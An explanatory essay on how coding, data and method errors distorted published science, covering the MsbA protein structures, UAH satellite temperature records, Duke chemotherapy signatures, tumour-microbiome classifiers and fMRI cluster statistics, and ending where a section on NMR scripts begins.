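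The swapped labels were a bug that inverted the maps, but the group's decision to believe a badly fitting model was a matter of judgement. Jeffrey calls the swap a simple mistake but finds it hard to understand how it survived five papers, and thinks the group paid more attention to reaching a publishable R factor than to how well the model fitted the map. *Structures of ABC transporters*, a 2020 review of MsbA's protein family, calls the work careless.

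### Conflicting evidence, and a second structure

Some researchers had doubts from the start. Christopher Higgins of Imperial College London, who studied the same family of transporters, told Gawrylewski that his group had known the 2001 structure was wrong but "couldn't prove why". Biochemical experiments on related proteins pointed to a different arrangement, but nobody else had a structure of a whole transporter of this type to compare with Chang's. In 2002 Kaspar Locher and Douglas Rees published the structure of a more distant relative, which did not agree with the MsbA structure. In Stephan's *A Tale of Two Transporters*, Locher, who later led a laboratory in Zurich, called the MsbA structure a surprise but also an impressive achievement.

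Dong, Yang and McHaourab (2005) provided more direct evidence in *Structural basis of energy transduction in the transport cycle of MsbA*. They attached small magnetic labels to chosen points on the protein and placed it in artificial membranes. The signal from each label indicates how tightly the protein is packed around it and whether water can reach it. Without ATP, MsbA was more loosely packed than in the crystal structures, and water entered from the side facing away from the cell's interior. Science published these results in its issue of 13 May 2005, directly before another of Chang's MsbA structures. The conflict did not prove the structures wrong, because a protein can take one shape in a crystal and another in a membrane.

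The biochemist Gregory Petsko wrote that several other researchers had been unable to publish because their findings seemed to contradict the X-ray structures. He knew of at least one whose grant application had failed for the same reason. Third Bit's *Sign Error => Five Papers Retracted* (2007) reproduces his account. By the time the five papers were retracted, other papers had cited them 729 times.

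In September 2006 Roger Dawson and Locher published a much higher-resolution structure of Sav1866, a close relative of MsbA. Closely related proteins normally fold in the same way, and the two structures were too different for both to be right. Chang's group rechecked its work and found the fault in the conversion program. The group retracted its three Science papers that December and the other two papers, in the Journal of Molecular Biology and the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, in 2007. Chang apologised to those who had relied on the structures.

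The group published corrected structures at the end of 2007. According to RCSB PDB's *Crystal Structure of MsbA from Salmonella typhimurium with AMPPNP, higher resolution form*, MsbA without ATP is open toward the inside of the cell, and a flexible hinge lets its two ATP-using parts move apart. When ATP or a similar molecule binds, these parts come together, the helices in the membrane rearrange, and the protein opens to the outside. Two months earlier, Borbat, Surendhran and colleagues (2007), in *Conformational Motion of the ABC Transporter MsbA Induced by ATP Hydrolysis*, had used magnetic and fluorescent labels to measure a 33-ångström change in the distance between the two ATP-using parts, which fits the large motion in the corrected structures.

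MsbA works as a pair of identical chains. *Current Progress in the Structural and Biochemical Characterization of Proteins* describes the structure that researchers now accept, in which each half of the part inside the membrane consists of four helices from one chain and two from the other. A model can show this arrangement only if its builders connect the helices correctly. The corrected structures were still in use in 2022, when *Structural basis for lipid and copper regulation of the ABC transporter MsbA* used one as a reference for the outward-facing form.

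### Measuring air temperature from orbit

Since late 1978, US weather satellites have carried instruments that pick up microwaves from oxygen in the air. Warmer oxygen emits more, so the readings indicate the temperature of thick layers of the atmosphere. John Christy and Roy Spencer of the University of Alabama in Huntsville (UAH) used these readings to build a long-term temperature record.

The most disputed part of the satellite record covered the lower troposphere, the lowest few kilometres of air. This layer seemed to be warming more slowly than the ground, and in the tropics it did not seem to be warming at all. Basic physics and climate models both predict that in the tropics it should warm faster than the surface. Critics of the models often cited the discrepancy, and RealClimate's *More satellite stuff* (2005) notes that Christy used the record in testimony to the US Senate.

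The satellites orbit over the poles and are meant to pass over any given place at the same local time each day, but their orbits drift. A satellite that initially passes over at 2 p.m. may, some years later, pass over closer to 6 p.m., when the ground has begun to cool. Its readings then show a drop in temperature that has nothing to do with climate. To remove this drop, researchers have to know how much the temperature normally changes between those hours. If it falls by 0.1°C, they should add 0.1°C to the later readings. A correction with the wrong sign subtracts 0.1°C instead, leaving the readings 0.2°C too low.

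### The wrong sign

Carl Mears and Frank Wentz work at Remote Sensing Systems (RSS), a research company in California that had built its own record from the same satellites. They took the normal daily rise and fall of temperature from a climate model, whereas Christy and Spencer had estimated it from the satellite readings. The instrument scans from side to side, and the local time is slightly later on one side of the satellite's path than on the other. In principle, dividing the temperature difference between the two sides by the time difference gives the rate at which the air is warming or cooling at that hour.

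Mears and Wentz explain in *A New Lower Tropospheric Temperature Dataset Using Microwave Sounding Unit Measurements* why this failed for the lower troposphere. No single view measures that layer alone. Views near the edge of the scan pass through more air and pick up more of the signal from higher layers, so UAH combined several views to cancel that signal. For each side of the scan, the formula takes four times the average of two inner views and subtracts three times the average of two outer views. But the inner and outer views also fall at different local times, and the formula magnifies the resulting temperature difference.

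In their example, the air at every height warms by 1°C an hour during the morning. On the side where the local time is earlier, the inner views are on average 14 minutes behind the point directly below the satellite, so they read 0.23°C lower. The outer views are 30 minutes behind and read 0.51°C lower. Four times −0.23 minus three times −0.51 is about +0.6, so the earlier side appears 0.6°C warmer than the centre when it should appear about 0.3°C cooler. The calculation therefore makes the morning's warming look like cooling.

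In a second example, only the ground temperature changes. The formula then gives the correct sign but a daily change about three times too small. Mears and Wentz thought most places on Earth would fall between these two cases.

In the tropics, UAH's correction for the lower troposphere had the opposite sign to its correction for the layer above. This made little physical sense, because much of the daily temperature cycle starts at the ground. Mears and Wentz wrote only that the formula was "perhaps" the cause. A later exchange of letters in Science was more direct, and RealClimate concluded from it that UAH had made a simple sign error. The worked example suggests the problem was less simple than a mistyped minus sign. The program may have calculated the formula just as Christy and Spencer wrote it, but the formula did not give the quantity they wanted. It counts as a coding error here because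 a step meant to remove the effect of drift increased that effect, but it is close to being a mistake in method.

### The corrected trend

UAH posted a corrected version, 5.2, on 7 August 2005, the week in which Science published Mears and Wentz's findings online. The warming trends from 1979 onward, in degrees Celsius per decade, were as follows:

| Record | Whole globe | Tropics |
|---|---|---|
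| UAH version 5.1, with the error | 0.087 | −0.015 |
| UAH version 5.2, corrected | 0.125 | 0.051 |
| RSS | 0.192 | 0.153 |

The correction raised UAH's global trend by about 40%, and in the tropics it turned a slight cooling into a slight warming. It closed a little over a third of the gap between the two records. In *Et Tu LT?*, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2005) attributed the rest of the gap to differences in how the groups joined readings from successive satellites into one series.

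In an announcement reproduced in Climate Audit's *Satellite Measurements* (2005), UAH thanked Mears and Wentz for "digging into our procedure and discovering this error" and pointed out that the change in the global trend, 0.035°C per decade, was within the published margin of error of 0.05. RealClimate first objected that the margin covered only the statistical fit of the trend line. After a contributor explained that it also allowed for uncertainty in how the record had been put together, RealClimate accepted the point but replied that the margin did not include outright mistakes. UAH's comparison is correct for the globe, but the tropical trend changed by 0.066, and most of the scientific dispute was about the tropics.

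UAH had already revised the record five times, by Christy's (2003) count, as it found and removed other distortions. In 1998 Wentz and his colleague Matthias Schabel had shown that the satellites were slowly losing height, which produced a false cooling of about 0.12°C per decade. Christy and Spencer corrected for this, but they made other adjustments at the same time that cancelled most of the resulting increase in the trend, so the overall trend changed little. Anyone who looked only at the total could have taken that as a sign that the record was sound. According to Mears and Wentz, the correction with the wrong sign dates from that revision.

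Christy and Spencer still saw a conflict between the observations and the models. Along with Mears, they helped write the chapter on measurement uncertainty (Mears, Forest and colleagues) in *Temperature Trends in the Lower Atmosphere*, a US government review. Near-final drafts of the review included the sentence "There is no longer evidence of this discrepancy." Christy (2006) told a House of Representatives committee that he could not accept this sentence because the report itself contained such evidence.

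### The satellite records since then

The records still differ, although all show warming. UAH's *Global Temperature Report* (2026) gives a trend of 0.16°C per decade from December 1978 to the end of 2025. Spencer (2025) gives the same trend through October 2025, with 0.22°C per decade over land and 0.13°C over the oceans.

*State of the climate* (Hausfather, 2026) compares three satellite records of lower-troposphere temperature, from UAH, RSS and the US weather agency NOAA. In all three, 2025 was the second-warmest year, after 2024. The records diverge after the early 2000s. RSS shows warming at about the same rate as the Earth's surface, which has warmed by roughly 0.2°C per decade since the 1970s, while UAH and NOAA show considerably slower warming. The fact that two of the three records show slower warming doesn't settle which rate is right, because all three groups depend on much the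 same satellites and have to make similar judgements about how to join their data.

Correcting for the time of day is still one of the hard parts, and Spencer called it "difficult to do well" in *Version 6.0 of the UAH Temperature Dataset Released*. He said UAH had kept using corrections based on observations partly to offer an alternative to RSS, which used a climate model. A model could have its own errors in the daily cycle, and a correction based on observations can also go wrong, as UAH's did in 1998. Fixing the sign error did not settle which method to use.

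### How a second group's answer helped

Chang's five papers appeared to support one another, but they all used the same conversion program, and Jeffrey thinks the first structures also influenced how the group interpreted its later maps. Dawson and Locher worked with a different protein, different crystals and their own analysis, so the swapped labels could not affect their result. RSS was less independent of UAH, because a fault in the satellites' instruments could have misled both groups in the same way. But RSS had obtained its own estimate of the daily cycle elsewhere, so a mistake in UAH's estimate could not have misled both.

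When two results disagree, it takes other evidence to show which is wrong. The new transporter structure was more convincing than Chang's because it had much higher resolution and Chang's had fit the data poorly. Mears and Wentz supported their higher tropical warming trend by pointing out that water vapour over the tropical oceans had increased by more than 2% per decade since 1988, which would be hard to explain if the air above had not warmed.

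Tracing the cause also took access to the other group's work. In an email published in Climate Audit's *Christy on Source Code* (2006), Christy said UAH had given RSS intermediate data files from 2003 onward, and later the code that corrected the lower-troposphere readings for drift. RSS had reproduced most of the other steps from UAH's papers and dozens of emails. RSS's own record had shown that something differed, and the shared files and code helped narrow the difference to one step. Outsiders could not have done the same for Chang's program because its source code was unavailable.

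Independent measurements can also agree despite errors in them. UAH had long cited the close match between its record and thermometers on weather balloons. Schmidt suggested the match was partly luck. Most of the balloons in the comparison flew at high latitudes, where the sign error had little effect, and daytime balloon readings had a separate bias that hid some of the warming. After the correction, UAH reported that agreement with the balloons was "still exceptionally good". If the balloon data matched the record about equally well before and after the correction, they were a poor test of the trend.

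## Genomics: shifted gene lists and false tumour microbes

Researchers usually test a medical prediction on patients whose outcomes they already know. Two prominent results in cancer genomics passed such tests because of faults in the data. A group at Duke University claimed to predict which chemotherapy would help a patient, and a group at the University of California San Diego claimed to identify a cancer's type from traces of microbes in the tumour. The Duke case also led to an official finding of misconduct, which has to be distinguished from the ordinary mistakes in the same work.

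### The Duke signatures

A microarray measures how active thousands of genes are in a sample of cells. In 2006 Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke used such measurements to predict how patients would respond to chemotherapy. They started with a standard panel of 60 cancer cell lines (cancer cells grown in the laboratory) and public data on how each line reacts to each drug. For each drug, they picked the most sensitive and the most resistant lines, found the genes whose activity differed most between the two groups, and trained a model on those genes to classify patients' tumours. They called each set of genes a signature.

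Doctors at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas wanted to use the method and asked two statisticians there, Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, to examine it. The Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012), a review by a US advisory body, reports that the statisticians could not reproduce the results from the published data and description. They had to work backwards, trying different cell lines and genes until the Duke group's software produced the published pictures.

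### A list shifted by one row

The signature for the drug cisplatin had 45 entries. When Baggerly and Coombes looked up the measurements for the listed genes, they saw no clear difference between sensitive and resistant cell lines. When they replaced each gene with the one in the next row of the table, the two groups separated clearly.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. A program compares five genes and selects the two whose activity differs most between sensitive and resistant lines. It then looks up their names in a file that begins with a heading. If it counts the heading as row 1, each name comes from one row too early:

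| Row | Gene | Difference in activity | Selected | Name printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.1 | No | |
| 2 | B | 2.9 | Yes | A |
| 3 | C | 0.2 | No | |
| 4 | D | 0.3 | No | |
| 5 | E | 3.4 | Yes | D |

The correct list is B and E, but the program prints A and D, which hardly differ between the groups. The list still has the right length and contains real genes. A chart drawn from the selected rows also looks right, because only the names are wrong.

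Something similar seems to have happened at Duke, because the software reproduced the published cisplatin chart exactly when given the correct rows. The Duke group told critics that most of the errors in its lists and figures were clerical and did not affect the tests. That is plausible for the shift alone, because a model that works from row positions gives the same predictions whatever names appear in the list. But anyone who built a test from the published list, or searched it for a biological explanation, would have used the wrong genes.

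The shift accounted for 41 of the 45 entries. The software did not select the other four, and two of them were not on the type of microarray that supplied the data. All four related to genes associated with DNA repair, and the Duke paper had singled them out as biologically convincing because cisplatin kills cells by damaging their DNA.

### Reversed labels and repeated patients

For another drug, pemetrexed, Baggerly and Coombes matched all 85 genes after correcting for the shift, but found that the group had swapped the labels "sensitive" and "resistant". Swapping the labels is more dangerous than getting a gene name wrong. If the method had worked, a model trained on swapped labels would have recommended the drug to the patients it was least likely to help.

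The data for doxorubicin, also called Adriamycin, had several errors. The Duke group reported testing its model on samples from 122 leukaemia patients, 23 sensitive to the drug and 99 resistant, but the source it cited had 94 sensitive patients and 28 resistant. In the training data, the "sensitive" group included the cell line NCI/ADR-RES, whose name stands for "adriamycin resistant". Only 84 of the 122 test samples were distinct, and one appeared four times, once as sensitive and three times as resistant. The group then issued a correction with a new list of 95 samples, of which 80 were distinct and six were labelled both sensitive and resistant.

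For every drug that Baggerly and Coombes could check in more than one place, at least one version had the labels reversed. They thought this mistake was easy to make in software that codes the groups as 0 and 1 instead of naming them. They also found that a paper on the drug temozolomide had printed the chart for cisplatin.

In a study meant to validate the method, the best published result was an AUC of 0.943, for the drug cyclophosphamide. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who responded a higher score than one who did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Baggerly and Coombes got 0.348 when they approximated the calculation from the raw data. When they carried out the general procedure without the errors, its predictions were no better than chance.

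### Three clinical trials

Duke opened three trials in 2007 and 2008 that used the signatures to choose patients' chemotherapy. By July 2010 they had enrolled 127 people, 56 with breast cancer and 71 with lung cancer, according to the Institute of Medicine. The choice was among standard drugs, so patients still received treatment, but they may have received a less suitable drug. One trial used the pemetrexed test, although Potti had written in a 2008 grant application that using it was probably "a little bit premature".

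Baggerly and Coombes began writing to the Duke group in November 2006. Nature Medicine published their criticisms a year later, alongside a reply in which Potti and Nevins said the method worked. Nature Medicine, the Journal of Clinical Oncology and Lancet Oncology rejected three further letters. Duke's leaders later said they had thought the dispute was about obscure statistical methods.

In 2008 Bradford Perez, a medical student in Potti's laboratory, also raised concerns. He resigned, took his name off the laboratory's papers and wrote a memo headed "Research Concerns". According to the *Duke Scandal Timeline*, officials persuaded him not to send a detailed report to the foundation that paid for his research. The Cancer Letter (2014), a newsletter that published the memo, pointed out that it contradicted Duke's claim to have received no whistleblower reports.

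Duke suspended the trials in October 2009, after Baggerly and Coombes had published their full reconstruction and the US National Cancer Institute (NCI) had raised concerns. It asked two outside statisticians to review the work. That November the Duke group posted new data for the cisplatin and pemetrexed tests. Baggerly and Coombes reported in *Modifications to "Deriving Chemosensitivity from Cell Lines"* that at least 43 of the 59 test samples were mislabelled. Baggerly sent this analysis to Duke. Nevins asked the university's leaders to keep it from the reviewers, and they agreed, on the grounds that it might bias the review. The reviewers judged the approach "viable and likely to succeed", but said they could not find a description of the methods detailed enough to replicate the findings. Duke restarted the trials early in 2010.

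The trials stopped again that July, a week after The Cancer Letter reported that Potti had falsely claimed to be a Rhodes Scholar. More than 30 statisticians had also written to the NCI to object. By then the NCI had failed to reproduce the cisplatin results and had told Duke to find the original data. William Barry, a Duke statistician, compared the cisplatin data given to the NCI with their source and found that the values differed. With the true values, the test no longer appeared to work. Duke ended the trials between November 2010 and February 2011, about four years after the first queries.

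### Bugs and misconduct at Duke

In November 2015 the Office of Research Integrity, part of the US Department of Health and Human Services, found that Potti had committed research misconduct. The department's *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2015) lists several altered data sets. Potti had reversed the recorded response of 24 of 133 patients used to test the doxorubicin signature, and switched the record of whether the cancer had returned for 46 of 89 samples in a lung cancer study. A grant application reported that 6 of 33 patients had responded to a drug, when only four had enrolled and none had responded. Duke's investigation led to the retraction of nine papers. Potti neither admitted nor denied the findings, and agreed to five years of supervision in any federally funded health research. The Cancer Letter's *ORI’s Deal with Potti Doesn’t Address The Role Duke Deans Played* (2015) criticised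 the settlement for not addressing Duke's own responsibility.

The reversal of the 24 patients left the totals unchanged, at 34 who responded and 99 who did not, because twelve had changed in each direction. An accident could do this, for example if someone sorted one column of a spreadsheet and not the others. But a random scramble normally weakens a real pattern and does not create one, and in this data set and others the wrong labels made the signature appear to work. Coombes had noticed the same tendency, and told the Duke Chronicle (*Cancer research questioned*, 2010) that the scrambled labels made Duke's results better than his own.

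The one-row shift was a coding error, and the reversals of whole groups probably were too, because they changed from one version to the next. The repeated samples were a data error. According to Duke's correction, the same samples appeared in several public files that the group had combined. Some faults were in the method. In the breast cancer validation study, for instance, the laboratory processed all the samples from one treatment before any from the other, so a change in the equipment could look like an effect of treatment. Baggerly and Coombes could not trace the four DNA-repair entries to the analysis, and the misconduct finding does not cover them.

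### Microbes in tumours

A few microbes are known to cause cancer, such as the human papillomavirus in the cervix and *Helicobacter pylori* in the stomach. But in *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach*, Poore, Kopylova and colleagues (2020) reported that most major cancers had a distinctive mixture of microbes, detectable even in blood. They had searched The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection of DNA and RNA sequences from patients, and most of their models identified the cancer type with 95 to 100% accuracy. The paper helped launch a company, Micronoma, and had 610 citations by the time Nature retracted it, according to Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article linking microbial DNA* (2024).

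*Caution regarding the specificities of pan-cancer microbial structure* (Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer, 2023), an early critique, questioned the handling of contamination and praised the team for sharing its data. The shared data made a more thorough examination possible. Two months later, *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (Gihawi, Ge and colleagues, 2023) reported two separate faults.

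### Human DNA counted as bacterial

A sequencing machine produces millions of short stretches of genetic code, called reads. In a tumour sample nearly all of them are human. To find microbes, Poore's team took the reads that had not matched a reference copy of the human genome and compared them with a database of about 60,000 microbial genomes.

This first filter let many human reads through. When Gihawi and colleagues compared the leftover reads with a newer and more complete human genome, they found an average of 1.4 to 3.3 million more human reads per sample, depending on the type of cancer. Some of the genomes in public microbial databases are unfinished drafts that contain bits of human DNA labelled as bacterial. The original study's database included many drafts but not the human genome, so human reads could be misidentified as bacterial.

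The resulting counts were far too high. In 156 bladder cancer samples, the original analysis found an average of 560,000 reads from *Streptococcus* and 411,000 from *Mycobacterium*, while the new analysis found averages of 36 and 6. Of the original bladder cancer counts of at least 10, 98.5% were at least ten times too high.

Gihawi and colleagues then tested the explanation on a single tumour. They built a database of only *Streptococcus* genomes, including drafts, and about 1.4 million pairs of reads matched it. Of the matching reads, 98.1% were human. When they added the human genome to the database, the number of *Streptococcus* matches fell to 10,792. The matching program worked as intended, so the fault was mainly a data error, together with a poor choice of database.

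### A normalisation step that marked the cancer type

The second fault arose later in the analysis. Different centres had sequenced the samples with different methods, which can change the counts even when the tumours don't differ. Before training its models, Poore's team therefore normalised the data, which means it adjusted the counts to remove such differences.

The most important microbe for identifying one cancer of the adrenal gland was Hepandensovirus, a virus of shrimp. Only one of the 17,625 samples had any reads from it, and that sample had two. None of the 79 adrenal tumours contained the virus, but after normalisation 71 of them had exactly the same value, 3.078874655, and only 77 samples of any other kind had a value that low. A model could therefore find 90% of these tumours with a single cut-off and wrongly include fewer than 1% of the other samples.

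Gihawi and colleagues ran a known-answer test. They selected 12,803 tumours and 66 groups of microbes for which every original count was zero. A table of zeros contains no information for telling cancers apart, so a sound analysis should do no better than chance. They replaced the zeros with the original team's normalised values and ran that team's code. For the typical cancer type, the models correctly recognised 94% of the tumours that had it and correctly ruled out 90% of those that did not. For 14 of the 32 cancer types, these models did at least as well as the published ones.

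This is leakage through preprocessing, in which a step before training adds information about the answer to the data. Gihawi and colleagues said they did not know exactly where the normalisation had gone wrong, so the cause may have been a bug or a method that did not suit data full of zeros.

### The authors' reply

In *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*, Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues (2024) defended the original conclusions. They pointed out that they had never given the normalisation program the cancer types. They also trained separate models on each sequencing centre's data and found that the original counts predicted cancer type as well as the normalised values did.

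Neither argument rules out leakage. If one centre sequenced most samples of a certain cancer, an adjustment for the centre can mark that cancer even if it uses no information about cancer types. Samples from one centre may then all carry much the same mark, so a comparison within that centre would not reveal it, but the published models used samples from many centres. In another test, accuracy fell as it should when the labels were shuffled, but the data had already been normalised. Shuffling at that stage breaks the link between a leaked mark and its label, so accuracy would fall with or without a leak.

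Sepich-Poore and colleagues found human sequence in only about 1% of the genomes in their database. They attributed the critics' lower counts to a more complete human reference genome, which did not exist in 2020, so it is reasonable not to blame them for lacking it. But most reads that disappear from the microbial count after filtering against a better human genome were presumably human. Even a small share of contaminated genomes can match many reads when a sample contains millions of human ones.

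Their best evidence came from redoing the analysis with the critics' filtering and database. They still found differences between cancer types, and models that performed better than chance. This result is much weaker than near-perfect identification, and it could reflect real microbes, contamination that varied between hospitals, or both.

Nature retracted the paper in June 2024 with the agreement of all its authors, after expert reviewers considered both sides. Rob Knight, who led the research, accepted the retraction but maintained that the major conclusions were true, according to *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science* in Becker's Hospital Review. Steven Salzberg, the senior author of the critique, told The Hospitalist that the reply had not dealt with the main errors.

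### Tumour microbes since the retraction

More than a dozen other studies had reused the faulty numbers. One claimed to predict patients' survival and drug response. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin withdrew it in *Retraction Note* because they could not reproduce their results after reprocessing the data with updated methods.

Salzberg's group has since recounted the microbes in 5,734 samples of tumour and normal tissue from 25 types of cancer. *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* found that the earlier counts were often more than 1,000 times too high. ecancer's *In extensive sequencing study scientists find few links between cancer and microbiome* reports that the group found no association with microbes for many of the cancers.

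The evidence no longer supports the claim that nearly every type of cancer has its own recognisable mix of microbes, but the question is still open for particular microbes and cancers. *Interkingdom microbiome physiology in colorectal cancer*, a 2026 review, explains that contamination and misread human DNA matter much less in stool, which is full of bacteria, than in blood or tumour tissue, which contain very few.

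### Why leaked labels produce high accuracy

Classifiers are trained to find whatever best separates the groups in the data. Real biological differences usually separate them imperfectly. A bacterium may be more common in one cancer than another, but many patients with the first will lack it and some with the second will have it. A mark left by the processing can be almost the same in every sample of a group, as it was for the shrimp virus. The training procedure has no information about where a pattern came from, so it gives the most weight to the one that separates the groups most cleanly, and the models appear most accurate where the processing errors are worst.

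Testing on held-out samples, which researchers set aside during training, does not reveal the leak if they normalised all the samples together first, because the held-out samples then carry the same marks. A bug that mixes up samples at random lowers accuracy, so researchers look for the reason. They are less likely to look for a leak, because it raises accuracy and gives them a result to publish. The same danger exists for classifiers trained on the internal activity of AI models.

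The microbes, rather than the accuracy, first drew Gihawi and colleagues' attention. Some of the most heavily weighted ones live in the sea or in extreme environments and had never been reported in humans. Such a check depends on features with recognisable names. The check using the table of zeros did not need them, only an input that contained no information and the normalised values that the original analysis had produced from it.

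## Bugs in tools that many laboratories share

Geoffrey Chang's five retracted papers seemed to support one another because they shared a faulty program. The same can happen across a whole field when many laboratories use one tool. Even if the laboratories recruit different people and collect their own data, a fault in the tool makes them more likely to be wrong in the same way, and readers may take their agreement as confirmation.

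If a program reports a non-existent effect in 5% of analyses, the rate researchers usually accept, two laboratories looking for the same non-existent effect will both find it about once in 400 tries. If a bug raises the rate to 30%, both will find it about once in 11 tries. These false agreements are even more likely if the program tends to make its mistakes in the same place.

### Testing brain-imaging software on people at rest

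Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in the brain, which changes with brain activity. Analysis software divides the brain into tens of thousands of small cubes, called voxels, and tests each one for activity. With 40,000 voxels and a threshold of p = 0.01, about 400 voxels would pass by chance. Noise is similar in neighbouring voxels, so many of these 400 form clusters. Researchers therefore often add a size threshold, accepting a cluster only if noise would produce one at least that large, anywhere in the brain, in no more than 5% of analyses.

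To set the size threshold, the software needs an estimate of how large chance clusters get. In *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015) tested whether the three most common packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI, estimate this accurately. They took scans of 396 healthy people resting in the scanner. They made up a task schedule, such as ten seconds of activity followed by ten of rest, and analysed the scans as if the people had followed it. Then they drew two groups of 10 or 20 people at random and used each package to compare them.

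This is a known-answer test because random groups of resting people do not differ systematically in their response to an imaginary task. Every significant cluster is therefore a false positive, and about 50 in every 1,000 comparisons should produce one. Eklund and his co-authors ran 1,000 analyses for each combination of settings, nearly two million in all. They published the work in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) in 2016, after adding data from 103 people from Oulu, Finland.

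The packages produced false clusters far more often than they should have, especially with the looser threshold for single voxels:

| Threshold for single voxels | Expected false positive rate | Rate in most tests | Part due to a bug in AFNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.01 | 5% | 15 to 40% | At most 3 to 5 points |
| p = 0.001 | 5% | 5 to 15% | At most 1 to 2 points |

These ranges come from *FMRI Clustering in AFNI* (Cox, Chen and colleagues, 2017), in which AFNI's developers summarised the 2016 results and reran some of the tests. The ranges leave out one FSL method that often stayed below 5%. The worst result in the 2016 paper was 70%.

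Eklund and his co-authors also tried a permutation test, which shuffles people between the groups thousands of times and measures the clusters that appear. The test requires no assumption about the shape of the noise, and its false positive rate was about 5% in every comparison of two groups. It was less reliable for tests of a single group, where the rate reached 40% in the worst case.

Critics objected that the resting scans might contain real activity that happened to match the made-up schedule. In *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018), the original team gave each person a different schedule, and the error rates did not fall. The team also found that signals from a large vein had caused some of the false positives in single-group tests, but these signals cancel out when researchers compare two groups.

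### The 15-year-old bug in 3dClustSim

AFNI's size thresholds came from a program called 3dClustSim. It fills a grid with random numbers, smooths them until they are about as blurred as real scans, rescales them to the right spread and counts the clusters of each size. Repeating this many times gives an estimate of how large chance clusters get.

Smoothing replaces each value with a weighted average of the values around it. At the edge of the grid, some of those values did not exist, and the program in effect treated them as zeros. This made the simulated noise too weak near the edges, so chance clusters rarely formed there, and it also distorted the rescaling. As a result, the size threshold was too low, and AFNI accepted some clusters it should have rejected. In one example from the 2015 paper, the corrected program set the threshold 15% higher.

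Eklund and Nichols reported the bug, and AFNI's developers fixed it in May 2015 by simulating a larger grid and trimming the edges after smoothing. AFNI's public log lists the change as "MINOR". Eklund and colleagues thought the bug was more serious, and attributed "particularly high" error rates to it and to AFNI's low estimate of how blurred the scans are.

The developers rejected this in a letter to PNAS, *FMRI Clustering and False Positive Rates* (Cox, Chen and colleagues, 2017). They ran the faulty and corrected versions with the same settings and found the small differences shown in the table. This direct comparison is the better evidence on how much the bug mattered. They also pointed out that SPM and one of FSL's methods had error rates similar to AFNI's, and that the 70% figure had not come from AFNI.

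### The assumption that caused most of the false positives

SPM and FSL calculated their size thresholds without 3dClustSim and still produced too many false clusters. All three packages assumed that the correlation between the noise at two points falls with the distance r between them along a bell-shaped, or Gaussian, curve, exp(−r²/2b²), where b sets the width. In real scans the correlation falls quickly at first and then tails off slowly. Cox and colleagues found that a mixture of two curves fits better:

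correlation = a × exp(−r²/2b²) + (1 − a) × exp(−r/c)

A brain-imaging study from August 2026, *Progression from mild cognitive impairment to dementia in Alzheimer's disease*, used this formula with a = 0.72, b = 3.4 and c = 12.1, where b and c are in millimetres. With these values, the correlation between points 20 millimetres apart is about 0.05, whereas a Gaussian curve with the same width at half height gives less than 0.000001. Real noise therefore forms larger clumps than the packages allowed for. The difference matters most at p = 0.01, because a looser threshold produces larger clusters.

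The packages also wrongly assumed that noise is equally smooth throughout the brain. False clusters appeared most often in regions where it is smoother, especially the posterior cingulate, which lies on the midline toward the back of the brain. Two laboratories with false findings would therefore be more likely to report the same region, and the second finding would look like a replication of the first.

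These assumptions were mistakes in the method, not bugs. At p = 0.01, replacing the Gaussian curve reduced AFNI's false positives much more than fixing the bug did. At p = 0.001, the two changes helped about equally. Even with both changes, AFNI's error rate stayed above 5% for schedules with blocks of activity.

News reports conflated the bug with the assumptions. *False-Positive fMRI Hits The Mainstream* (Neuroskeptic, 2016) collected headlines such as Wired's "Bug in fMRI software calls 15 years of research into question".

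### How many brain studies were affected

*Cluster failure* (2016) said its results put in doubt the validity of some 40,000 fMRI studies, roughly the number of all papers that mention fMRI in their title or abstract. In the NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), Nichols regretted the number and made a better estimate. About 80% of the papers contained original data, 59% of those corrected for testing many voxels, and 79% of those used cluster sizes, which leaves about 15,000. About a quarter of these, some 3,500, used a threshold of p = 0.01 or looser. The authors asked PNAS to replace "40,000" with "a number of". PNAS first refused, saying the change concerned interpretation rather than fact, but later published the correction.

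In 2018 Nichols and his co-authors lowered their estimate to about 2,500 papers out of 23,000. Nichols had estimated in 2016 that another 13,000 papers had not corrected for multiple tests at all, which is a worse problem than the one the group had found.

AFNI's developers called the original conclusions "unnecessarily alarmist" because they emphasised the worst result out of more than 3,000. Flandin and Friston, two developers of SPM, wrote in *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* (2017) that cluster sizes mislead only when the first threshold is too loose, and that this was well known. Eklund and his co-authors later found raised error rates in some data even at p = 0.001. Even if the weakness was well known, many users had not acted on it. In a sample of 480 studies that Nichols used, 53 of the 68 that used FSL had a threshold of 0.01 or looser, compared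 with 28 of the 298 that used SPM. FSL's default was 0.01 and SPM's was 0.001. Most researchers seem to have kept the default, so a poor default can produce correlated errors even in software without bugs.

None of these estimates counts the papers that used the faulty 3dClustSim. AFNI was the main package in only 57 of the 480 studies, but other laboratories used its tool too. *Big problems for common fMRI thresholding methods* (2015), from Stanford's centre for reproducible neuroscience, described papers that used FSL or SPM for most of their analysis and AFNI for this one step. It suggested that the tool was popular because it gave "better results". Researchers who try several tools and keep the one that produces the most findings will tend to choose one with a fault that creates them, even if they don't mean to cheat.

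### Chemical shifts that depended on the operating system

Chemists use nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) to work out the structure of molecules. In a strong magnetic field, each atomic nucleus responds at a frequency that depends slightly on the atoms around it. Chemists report this difference as a chemical shift, in parts per million (ppm). To choose between possible structures, they calculate the shifts each one would produce and compare them with the measured shifts.

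A flexible molecule keeps changing between several shapes, called conformers. Chemistry software writes the energy of each conformer to one file and its shifts to another. In 2014 Patrick Willoughby, Matthew Jansma and Thomas Hoye published a guide in Nature Protocols with scripts for combining these files into an average. Conformers with lower energy count more, because the molecule spends more time in them. In outline, Willoughby's *nmr-data_compilation.py* worked like this:

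```
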